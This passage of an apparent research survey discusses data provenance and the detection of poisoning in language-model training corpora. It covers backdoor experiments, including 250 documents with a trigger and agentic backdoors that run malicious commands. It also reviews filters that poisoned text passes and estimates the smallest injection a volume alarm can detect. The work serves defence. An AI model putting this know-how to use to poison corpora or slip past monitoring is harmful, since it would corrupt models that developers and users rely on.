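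**Comparing a page across crawls.** Graf and colleagues suggest treating pages with new comments as riskier, but they have not tested this. This comparison needs an earlier copy of the page, which did not exist for about a third of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive. Also, a comment that an attacker posted before the crawler's first visit looks like part of the original page.

Developers could get some of the same protection without flagging suspicious changes, by removing duplicates differently. Olmo 3 keeps the newest of several near-copies, which favours late additions. Keeping the oldest would leave out a comment that an attacker added to an old page, as long as the page had otherwise changed little. It would also leave out genuine corrections and updates.

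**Separating comments from the main text.** Graf and colleagues propose text extractors that recognise comments and either remove them or filter them more strictly. In their sample, 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress. A rule that removed all WordPress comments but no others would cut an attacker's chance of success per page from 0.13% to about 0.02%, assuming that comments on other systems survive filtering equally well. The attacker would then need about 1.3 million attempts, instead of 190,000, to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus.

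Removing comments would lose little text, since few crawled pages have any. Forums and question-and-answer sites are harder because visitors' posts are the main text and often the reason to collect the page. Removing comments also would not stop attackers who own the site or edit an article directly. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, although this would penalise honest blogs with open comment sections. They also suggest that site owners could require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments.

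Carlini and colleagues mention a third approach, in which a developer accepts a caption for an image only if the two appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. The same rule could apply to factual claims in text, but a developer would have to count the repetitions before removing duplicates.

Repetition across sites is good evidence only when the sites are independent. A rule that rewards repetition would favor the Pravda network, which has many hosts. It would also remove a lot of accurate information that only one site publishes, such as a dog walker's prices. The problem is worst in languages with little text online, where an accurate statement may appear on a single site and a dozen cheap domains could outnumber it.

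## Recording where training data came from

Provenance is the record of where a document came from, when somebody collected it and what they did to it afterwards. It is separate from integrity and quality, so a developer can hold a file that matches its hash and passes every quality filter without knowing who wrote the text in it. A dog walker's price list has a clear origin but makes poor training text, while Poison Fountain's faulty code mostly passes quality filters and can appear on the site of anyone who signs up.

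*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, uses "provenance" only for the origin of data and "lineage" for the history of its later changes. Anyone investigating poisoning needs both, so this section uses "provenance" to cover the two. The survey also distinguishes the levels at which a record can apply, from the open web through datasets and documents down to sentences and tokens. Most records now in use describe whole datasets, whereas attackers add individual documents.

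### The fields of a useful record

An investigator following up an alarm has to trace the suspect text, quarantine it, remove it if the suspicion is confirmed, and decide whether to retrain any model already trained on it. Each field in a document's record helps with at least one of these steps.

| Field | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|
| Full address | Compare the document with archived copies of the page, and remove it |
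| Host | Find everything else from the same site and quarantine it together |
| Owner, if known, and date of last registration | Find the owner's other sites, and separate text from before and after a sale |
| Capture time | Check whether an edit, a reversion or a sale happened just before |
| Snapshot | Identify other corpora that contain the same copy |
| Version of the pipeline, filters passed and scores | Tell a change on the web from a change in the pipeline |
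| Hashes of the original page and the final text | Find exact copies, and confirm that the text is the one collected |
| Addresses of duplicates that the pipeline removed | Find the other sites that carried the text |
| Training runs that used the document, and how often | Decide which models may need retraining |

In the example of the invented printer company, 400 documents discussed the company before an attacker added 250 more. An alarm about the company would point to all 650. From the host field, an investigator might find that 250 of them came from 40 sites, and from the registration dates, that most of those sites had changed hands in the same month. The investigator could then quarantine everything captured from the 40 sites after the sales, including pages on other subjects, and keep the older pages.

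The clean-up can fail if the record omits the addresses of removed duplicates. Suppose the attacker had instead posted the same text on all 40 sites. The pipeline would keep one copy, and the record would list only that copy's site. If the developer blocked that site, the pipeline would keep a copy from one of the other 39 in the next version of the corpus.

At 300 bytes each, records for the 9.97 billion documents available to Olmo 3's developers would take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The records also make later searches fast, as Šuppa and colleagues showed in tests on Slovak web text. The owner is the hardest field to fill in because registration records often withhold the name, but the registration date is usually public.

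Records of training runs matter because nobody knows how to clean a poisoned model reliably. IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, spent several years on a programme to detect and remove backdoors. The programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because the people who use them often have little or no access to the training data. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. A developer who wants to be sure a backdoor is gone has to retrain the model without the poisoned documents, and so has to know which ones they are.

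Sometimes the first sign of poisoned data is a strange answer from the model. Investigators can then search the web or the corpus for text that supports the answer. Hohensinner and colleagues call this kind of search provenance-inferring, and warn that it finds documents that could justify the answer but doesn't show that the model learned from them. Deleting those documents might leave the poisoned data that caused the answer in place.

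### Cards, Croissant and bills of materials

Research on data records and research on poisoning seem to have developed largely separately. Security researchers do recognise weak provenance as a problem, and Natanzi and Tang list it among the vulnerabilities of data collection. But Hohensinner and colleagues left security and data quality out of their survey, and *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 studies, treated papers on dataset documentation as out of scope. Current record formats were built mainly to help people find, load and license data.

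The simplest format is the dataset card, a page on a public hub such as Hugging Face that describes a dataset's contents, origin and licence terms. The hub also keeps a revision history, so a developer can note exactly which version they trained on and compare it with the next. The detail in a card depends on its author. Hohensinner and colleagues describe an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets by Longpre and colleagues, which drew attention to public datasets with no stated licence. Model documentation is patchy too. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 pages of model documentation on Hugging Face and found that only 44.2% of models had a card.

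Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Contributors from Google, Meta, Hugging Face, NASA and several universities helped develop it (*Croissant*, 2024). A Croissant record is stored alongside the data and gives the dataset's name, licence and creators, a list of its files, the structure of its tables, and which parts are for training and which for testing. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of datasets now have one, and that the AI conference NeurIPS requires one with every submission to its dataset tracks.

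Many of these records contain little detail, because the hubs generate them automatically when somebody uploads a dataset. Al Attrach and colleagues uploaded seven open datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle and compared the hubs' records with those from their own tool, which reads the files directly. Their tool recorded the size and SHA-256 hash of every file, while the hubs gave placeholder links or one checksum for a whole archive. The hubs' records also left out details such as the licence and publication date. Fuller records take little time to generate, since the tool took about half a minute or less on each of nine test datasets, the largest nearly 10 gigabytes.

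The researchers also deliberately removed a file, renamed another and changed a column name in some datasets, and the format's validator caught each change. None of these changes resembles poisoning. Altering a sentence leaves the file names and columns unchanged, so only a hash would reveal it. In a text corpus, one file may hold many thousands of documents, and a hash of the file can't show which of them changed.

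A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that users who hear of a flaw in one can check whether they depend on it. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published minimum contents for such a list for AI systems (G7, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* describes seven groups of entries, one of which covers the identity and provenance of datasets. Morgan Lewis's *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) adds that the entries include hashes and the model's lineage, and that they supplement the ordinary software list.

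Developers can write these lists in SPDX or CycloneDX, two established formats that can describe datasets. *Minimum Elements*, a developer's first attempt to map such requirements to CycloneDX, represents each training dataset as a component of type "data". Someone could then quickly check whether a model used FineWeb, but not whether it used a particular website, unless the entry pointed to a fuller record.

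Of these formats, only content credentials apply to single items. They follow a standard from C2PA, an industry coalition, and attach signed information to a media file about who made it and how it was edited. They work better for news photographs than for web pages, because a curation pipeline that extracts plain text discards the file along with its credential. There appears to be no published count of how many training datasets have a bill of materials, or how many of their items carry credentials.

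### What officials ask for

The most detailed official advice on data records is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its partners. The agencies recommend logging how data moves through an AI system in a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Anyone who revises a dataset should also digitally sign the revision. Anyone can calculate a hash, but a signature requires a secret key, so it ties the change to a particular person. Before each training run, the developer should check the certificate of the database that holds the data, and stop and audit the database if the check fails.

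Other parts of the advice are hard to reconcile with how developers build language models. NSA and its partners tell organisations to use only authoritative sources as far as possible. If an organisation can't check web-crawled data thoroughly, they advise against using it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Most of Olmo 3's training text came from Common Crawl, so a developer who followed this advice strictly would have little text left to train on.

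The agencies recommend that curators who publish lists of web addresses download the content again from time to time and remove or flag anything that has changed. This would catch a replaced image, but the agencies don't ask anyone to track how much a source contains from one snapshot to the next. They also recommend using algorithms before training to check individual data points for statistical outliers.

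Their one rule about the speed of change is that slow change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. The rule is meant for data that a finished system receives in use. It would work badly on a training corpus, where harmless changes can also be abrupt, such as Common Crawl's wider coverage in 2017 or Lsjbot's burst of Cebuano articles.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems published by NIST, the American standards agency. It is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common language, so it does not require anyone to keep records or watch sources for change. Among other measures, it discusses watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a developer builds into a model's output so that others can recognise it. A watermark could fill a gap in a document's record by showing that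 a machine wrote the text. But Vassilev and colleagues found no watermarking method that works against every attack.

Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training data, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and its level of detail reflects this. Companies report the amount of text as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion, so a corpus could grow ten-thousandfold without leaving the middle range. They also need not disclose the exact mix of sources.

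Companies must also list the top 10% of domains they crawled themselves, ranked by amount of content. This list excludes pages from Common Crawl, because the template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset that a company only has to name. A small site like the dog walker's would rarely be listed, whether the company crawled it or got it from Common Crawl.

Under the template, a company that trains its model on more data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a significant difference, and link to earlier versions. An outsider could compare two versions and see that a domain had been added to the list, a coarse sign that the data's composition had changed. The Commission doesn't ask companies to make this comparison or to report unexpected changes in their sources.

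By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found four training data summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the leading developers still had not published any. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rule until August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

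The researchers scored the five documents on up to 242 points. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had trained on public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information. The scores measure how well a company filled in the template, so even the Apertus summary would be only a starting point for tracing a poisoned page.

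California has had a similar law, AB 2013, since January 2026. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the twelve things developers must disclose, including the sources of their datasets, whether they cleaned or modified the data, when they collected it and whether collection is ongoing. If someone knew when an attack had happened, the collection dates would help them work out which models it could have reached. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), xAI asked an appeals court in November 2026 to stop the state from enforcing the law against it. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

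### Records that help attackers, get lost or mislead

Publishing a full record helps attackers choose targets. Graf and colleagues could estimate the chances that a planted comment would reach the training data because Olmo 3's developers had released their extractor and filters. Carlini and colleagues could estimate the cost of buying expired domains because the datasets listed their web addresses. Secrecy offers limited protection, since everyone knows that developers use Wikipedia and Common Crawl. A developer could keep the document-level record private, show it to auditors, and publish only a hash of it, so that auditors could check that the record had not been changed.

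The European Commission suggests another compromise for domains that a summary leaves out. If copyright holders or others with a legitimate interest ask whether a company collected material from a particular domain, the company would voluntarily tell them. This reveals much less than a complete list, but attackers with their own site might still be able to use such a request to find out whether their pages had been collected.

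Records also get lost as data passes between people. Olmo 3's scientific papers came through two earlier datasets, and if either set of curators had dropped the original addresses, nobody further along could have restored them from the text alone. Rewriting breaks the link more thoroughly, because the hash of a page reworded by a language model no longer matches anything on the web. The pipeline therefore has to carry the old record forward. Graf and colleagues found that many planted claims survive rewriting, so a claim can remain in the data after the evidence of who planted it is gone. If the pipeline merges several pages into one document, that document needs the records of all of them.

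The NSA and its partners recommend storing every lasting change to an item as a new entry, with a description of the change. They accept that organisations may need to delete old material that is no longer relevant. A developer who deletes the text should still keep its record, or investigators will be unable to trace the item's history past that point.

A record can also be false. The NSA warns that a system's security is at risk if an attacker modifies the information that describes its data. The crawler itself observes a page's address and capture time, but the author's name and publication date usually come from the page, where the site's owner can write anything. Investigators should give those two fields much less weight because they are easier to fake.

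Even a complete and accurate record doesn't make a source trustworthy. Researchers know a great deal about where the Pravda network's articles come from, which lets developers exclude them. Reputation can also mislead. CGS.org once belonged to a nonprofit research centre, so a developer whose records listed the host but no ownership dates would credit the generic posts there now to the centre. Sites with unknown owners are often harmless. A rule that accepted only sites with a named owner would exclude many small businesses and personal blogs, but would admit any propaganda outlet that registered its sites openly.

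## What searches of real corpora have found

Several teams have searched real datasets for tampering or for defects that closely resemble it. They found adverts, spam, deliberately faulty code and a great deal of state propaganda, but no backdoors. Every search had gaps that could have hidden an attack.

### Domains with changed images and new owners

Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had been bought, requiring both a new purchase date and changed images. In CC3M, most of the images still online no longer matched their original hashes, but only three domains met both conditions, and none of the three was an attack.

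One study of LAION-400M compared images downloaded in April and August 2022 with the numerical summaries released with the dataset in November 2021. An image counted as changed if its similarity to the original, which is 1 for identical images, fell below 0.99. By April, 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image, and by August 4.2 million did. If owners had kept replacing images at the pace of the first five months, the August total would have been about 5 million. Many of the first 4.1 million domains may therefore have been counted for reasons other than new images, such as small differences in how the two downloads resized or compressed the same image.

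None of the few thousand domains that the researchers examined looked malicious, but a sample of this size could miss many attacks. If they had drawn 3,000 domains at random and found nothing malicious, up to 0.1% of all domains could still be malicious, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size. Among 4.2 million domains, that would be 4,200.

The search of CC3M skipped domains with ten images or fewer. The researchers' own test attack on LAION-400M used 1,000 images, and an attacker could collect that many from 100 domains with ten images each, all small enough to be skipped. The search would also have missed an attacker who restored the original images before it began.

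### The Slovak content farm

Šuppa and colleagues were looking for defects rather than attacks. They gave their AI agent no list of likely defects and let it read at most 300 documents per run, but it could run unlimited counts using the recorded addresses, crawl dates and language scores. Each run cost less than $3. Besides the content farm on Firebase, the agent reported Czech text labelled as Slovak, adult spam, and a collection of machine-translated articles.

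Whether a volume alarm would have detected the farm depends on what it counted. In the snapshot from early February 2023, the farm supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents, making the Slovak part about 1.6 times as large as it would otherwise have been. But the size of Common Crawl's archive has varied almost twofold since 2019, so an alarm on the total number of Slovak documents might well have missed it.

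Under the researchers' own test, an alarm on the share of Slovak documents from Firebase's two domains would have first fired on a snapshot from around the start of October 2022, four months before the peak. The test's limit works out at about 6.4% of Slovak documents. A limit based on the data available at the time would have been lower, because until then the two domains had supplied less than 1% of Slovak documents. The alarm might then have fired a snapshot or two earlier, but with more false alarms.

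The timing matters less to a developer who assembles a corpus afterwards, since all the snapshots already exist, but that developer has to look at the two domains' share over time. Their documents appear in only 23 of the 96 snapshots, and by the last one their share had fallen to 0.39%. A developer who checked only the newest snapshot would have seen nothing unusual, even though the farm made up more than 5% of the finished corpus.

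An alarm would have detected a real anomaly, but probably not an attack. Many of the host names were phrases, such as the Slovak for "how to get rich", followed by random letters. The pages contained incoherent text about finance and other subjects, pieced together from fragments copied from elsewhere. This suggests that the owner wanted visitors from search engines and was not trying to influence language models.

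Stricter filters would have raised the farm's share of the corpus from 5.3% to about 8.6%. The researchers tried higher thresholds for language score and duplication, and required three other language detectors to agree that a page was in Slovak. Of the farm's documents, 86.6% passed, compared with 52.0% of all other documents.

The machine-translated articles are a harder case and look more like the work of a patient attacker. The agent found 73,835 of them, mostly about health and lifestyle, on hundreds of domains that seemed to have been hijacked or reused. Their URLs contained Russian words spelled in Latin letters, a sign that someone had translated the same Russian articles in bulk. They made up only 0.28% of the documents but 3.2% of the words. Their share of documents was steady, at 0.30% in the newest eight snapshots and 0.27% before that, apart from a brief rise to 0.9% in late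 2021. A monitor that started after 2021 would have counted them as a normal part of the Slovak web.

The Slovak speaker who checked the agent's findings reviewed 14 of these articles and judged only one defective. The speaker saw the text without its web address, so could not see the repetition across domains, and was asked to judge language and usefulness, not accuracy. Šuppa and colleagues therefore kept the finding in their test suite as unconfirmed. Nobody has shown that the articles are false or that anyone meant to influence a model, but poisoned text written in the same style would have passed the same review.

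The content farm could have been found without the agent. A random sample of 300 documents would include about 16 from the farm, and cheaper methods based on such samples also found it. But a random sample that size would probably miss a small attack. If an attacker had put 250 poisoned documents into the 26.5 million, the sample would have only about a 1 in 350 chance of including any of them.

Other searches have also relied on samples. Luccioni and Viviano, for example, analysed only 1% of Common Crawl's files because of hardware limits, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025). That paper instead indexes a complete training dataset so that people can search all of it. Such a search would find every copy of a phrase planted in 250 documents, provided somebody already knew what to search for.

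### Faulty code and tarpit pages

Zhang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, first identifying sites that served the output of anti-AI tools and then checking what Common Crawl had stored from them. They collected 173 candidate addresses from Reddit posts and comments. They kept the eight sites that members had publicly said were serving generated text, and downloaded every page Common Crawl held from them.

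The archive contained generated output from three of them. Common Crawl copied their pages 704 times between January and June 2026 and stored 564 distinct documents. Most of these came from the Nepenthes tarpit, and only 14 from Poison Fountain's own address. The other five contributed none, for ordinary reasons such as one blocking AI crawlers and another filling its pages with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run.

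The true number is certainly higher. The developer of Iocaine, another tarpit, runs two sites from which Common Crawl stored 4,353 distinct documents, nearly eight times as many as from the other three addresses together. The total excludes them because no Reddit post in the data mentioned them. Sites that serve Poison Fountain's text from their own addresses are even harder to count, because a search for known phrases doesn't find the text, and a site won't be on any list if its owner never mentions the arrangement.

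Even with Iocaine's two sites, the total is under 5,000 documents across six archives of about two billion pages each. No alarm on the size or make-up of the whole crawl could detect so few documents. An alarm on individual hosts might have flagged a new site with several hundred pages of nonsense, but new sites of that size are common.

The researchers then checked whether any of this had reached FineWeb, a finished corpus that at the time covered crawls up to June 2025. Only the Nepenthes tarpit was old enough to appear in those crawls, and four of them had captured 53 of its pages in total. The researchers scanned the FineWeb documents from two of the four, more than 443 million, and found one tarpit page. Its capture time matched Common Crawl's record to the second. The crawl it came from had captured 34 tarpit pages, and FineWeb's filters let through about 3% of such pages in the researchers'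 tests, so they would have expected about one to remain.

The researchers also tested how well public pipelines for web text separate Poison Fountain's output from genuine writing. The table gives the share of documents each pipeline kept.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
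| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Ordinary pages did badly partly because only 28.1% of them were in English. Genuine documentation is a better comparison, since most of Poison Fountain's text imitates it. The faulty text did about as well as genuine documentation under C4 and DCLM-Baseline, and much better under FineWeb. The pipelines evidently respond to how documentation looks and not to its errors.

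Poison Fountain's code also passed the filtering almost as often as real source code, and the filtering barely changed the share of it that was faulty. Among the samples that people had checked by hand, 66.5% were faulty before filtering and 65.2% afterwards.

Quality classifiers, which are trained to recognise good text, did no better. The one used for DCLM-Baseline rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text as worth keeping, compared with 11.2% of real English pages, although other steps in that pipeline removed nearly all of both. The researchers also asked six language models to find the errors, using the same criteria as the human judges. On a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the humans themselves.

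Three poisoning attacks from earlier research, all shown to affect models, gave a similar result, with survival rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the matching clean text. Filters like these judge a document's form, so developers can't count on them to remove poison that looks like ordinary text or code. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating public announcements of such tools as a warning, since this doesn't depend on the content. They did not train any models on the material, so its effect in these quantities is unknown.

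### What chatbots take from the Pravda network

The Pravda network's articles can reach a chatbot's answers through the model's training, which is poisoning, or through web search. Most of the evidence comes from asking chatbots questions. A link to a Pravda page in an answer shows that the chatbot looked the page up, but not what the model learned in training.

There is some evidence that Russian organisations want to influence training data. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American, British and EU sanctions. The plans include reference websites built so that crawlers would copy them into AI datasets, and an operation aimed at Germany with more than 200,000 web pages and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. The plans are evidence of intent but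 don't show what the operations achieved. The Pravda network seems to have a different operator. *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, names the network's founder as Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer from Crimea.

The best-known support for the idea came in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that called a claim disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

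In April 2025, researchers in Britain and Switzerland put 13 questions in English to four chatbots. They asked each question four times in each country, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the link to support the claim, and most of the others treated it as unverified or disputed.

Whether chatbots cited the Pravda network depended mostly on the type of question. According to *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 14 of the 34 citations came in answers to NewsGuard's questions, and the other 20 in answers to questions that matched very specific Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about well-known, widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the network because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published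 little or nothing. They argue that if the network had changed the models more generally, its sites should have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions.

This is a good argument against a broad effect on models, but the researchers acknowledge that people may create data voids deliberately. Somebody who wants a chatbot to repeat a story would do well to choose a subject that nobody else covers. Thirteen questions are also too few to rule out an effect on particular subjects.

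A later test, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about data voids, which are subjects with little coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their 128 answers. GDI, which studies disinformation, attributes this to the models' web searches. Because the test focused on obscure subjects, it is weak evidence of how often the models repeat such claims in the average conversation.

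The largest test had similar results. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during the 2026 Latvian election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian answers. But only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate did not rise before the election, so the researchers attribute the citations to the way assistants choose sources, not to a coordinated campaign.

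The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. The estimate multiplies survey results on who uses chatbots for news by Google search statistics and several other figures, so an error in any of them changes the total. It covers what people read and doesn't show how the material got into the answers.

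None of these tests examined a training corpus, although the network's domains are public and easy to search for. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the model's developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including those of the Pravda network, from its Russian-language data. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way.

A blocklist works only after someone has identified the network. The German site started publishing in June 2023, but the French agency VIGINUM did not expose the network until February 2024. An alarm for new hosts that publish at an unusual rate might have been useful during those eight months. A blocklist also misses copies of the articles on other sites, including any that quote the network without linking to it.

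The network's growth isn't steady either. Centrum.cz reports that the German site published more than 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but averaged only about 100 a day in June 2026. A monitor using the earlier output as its baseline would have reported a collapse in output by then.

### State media in Chinese web text

Comparing text instead of web addresses also finds copies on other sites. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, did this for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open corpus that combines five collections of web text. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, they broke each of the corpus's 189.5 million Chinese documents into sequences of five words and compared these with articles that the state had scripted for newspapers and articles from an official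 Communist Party study app. The similarity score is 0 when two texts share no such sequence and 1 when their sequences match exactly, and the researchers counted any document that scored 0.2 or more.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, met this standard, roughly 41 times the share that came from the Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned party plenums (meetings of the Communist Party's leadership), the share was 24%. The method presumably also counts independent articles that quote an official speech at length, and it misses reworded propaganda.

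The researchers also tested whether such text can change a model. They gave the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 extra training on a sample of state-scripted articles, then asked it questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that, after only 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's in about 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Extra training on ordinary Chinese web text moved the answers in the same direction, but less. The effect of the state-scripted articles would probably be weaker in a normal corpus, because they would be mixed with far more text from other sources, whereas the experiment trained the model on them alone.

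This can happen without anyone trying to influence AI. State media write mainly for Chinese readers, and other sites copy the articles. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2026) that such efforts to shape public discussion can affect language models "sometimes unintentionally". A change alarm would be of little use here, because the propaganda has presumably been on the Chinese web for as long as anyone has crawled it, and so would already be in the baseline.

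### Russian files on Wikimedia Commons

In 2026 a Polish expert raised a similar worry about Wikimedia Commons, the free collection of more than 140 million images, sound recordings and videos that Wikipedia draws on. *Expert warns Russian content on Wikimedia Commons could influence AI*, published by Science in Poland, reports that Mariusz Żabiński, who advises Poland's foreign ministry on disinformation, searched the English version for "annexation of Crimea". More than 40 of the 51 results came from the Russian president's website or a Sevastopol television station. They included footage of rallies supporting the annexation and photographs of the treaty signing. Żabiński argued that Russia was using the site for propaganda, and that AI systems trained on the files and their captions could absorb Russia's view of events.

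Wikimedia Polska, the association that supports Wikimedia projects in Poland, rejected the charge after consulting Commons volunteers. It saw no evidence of coordinated Russian interference and said the results were mainly due to copyright. Commons accepts only freely licensed files, and the Russian president's website publishes some of its photographs under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. One volunteer said contributors use these photographs because they are free. News agencies usually sell their pictures, so a Ukrainian view of the same events may be scarce on Commons even if nobody has tried to keep it out.

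Both sides may be partly right. The imbalance is real, and a model trained on those files would be exposed to it whatever its cause. But Żabiński's figure is a single count for one search phrase, with no earlier count for comparison, so it doesn't show that anything has changed. He also warned that images could carry hidden instructions for AI systems, but offered no evidence that any on Commons do.

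Commons shows who added each file and when, so the upload records could help settle whether there was coordination. If several long-standing volunteers had added the 40 or so files over many years, Wikimedia Polska's explanation would be very likely. A burst of uploads from a few new accounts would support Żabiński.

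## Poisoning too small or too slow to raise an alarm

An alarm for unexpected change can detect an attack only if the attack changes a source by more than the source normally varies. Simple backdoors require far smaller changes, and the amount of poison they need hardly depends on the size of the corpus.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Earlier experiments usually fixed the poisoned share of the training data, often at 0.1%. If attackers needed a fixed share, they would have to publish more poison for larger corpora, which would make them easier to detect by volume. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of documents instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, though some of the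 smaller ones used half or twice that. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a passage of ordinary writing, a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned from them would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

The researchers tested the backdoor by measuring how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the models' output. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

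The researchers found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and very little on how much clean text came between them. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

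Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues did include that stage. Their gibberish backdoor clearly survived when the poison made up a million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%), but not when it made up 100,000. The 420,000 tokens in 250 documents fall between those amounts, so the question is still open.

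More harmful behaviour seems to need more poison. Zhang and colleagues could not plant a backdoor that made a model comply with dangerous requests, even by poisoning 0.1% of the data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the same share, about 500,000 short documents, led a 4-billion-parameter agent to run a malicious command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. These rates are higher than a single attempt would give, because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the rate was 1.4%. The paper did not test the ordinary-text trigger with so few documents.

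In the same experiments, larger models were easier to poison. With the ordinary trigger and 0.1% of the data poisoned, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Nobody appears to have published a test of the 250-document result on a model larger than 13 billion parameters, and the strongest models in use are probably much larger.

General damage to a model follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted, and compared how well they predicted clean text. The loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share:

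loss of quality ≈ C × (poisoned share)ᵃ

The values of C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. Under the simplest mathematical assumptions, a would be 2, and halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured values of a were not whole numbers, which the researchers attribute to rare but informative examples in the data. For any positive a, a fixed quantity of poison does less damage as the corpus grows. Someone who wants to make models worse in general, as the operators of Poison Fountain do, therefore has to keep publishing more, which makes a volume alarm more likely to go off.

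### The smallest injection a volume alarm can detect

For a source with N documents whose monthly growth has a standard deviation of σ, the number of extra documents needed to reach a standard score of z is roughly

n ≈ z × σ × N

Suppose the alarm goes off at a score of 4, the threshold for an error in Amazon's data-quality system, and the source normally varies by 5% a month. A source with a million documents would need about 200,000 extra ones (221,000 if growth is measured in logarithms) to set it off. If an attacker added 250 documents, the score would be 0.005.

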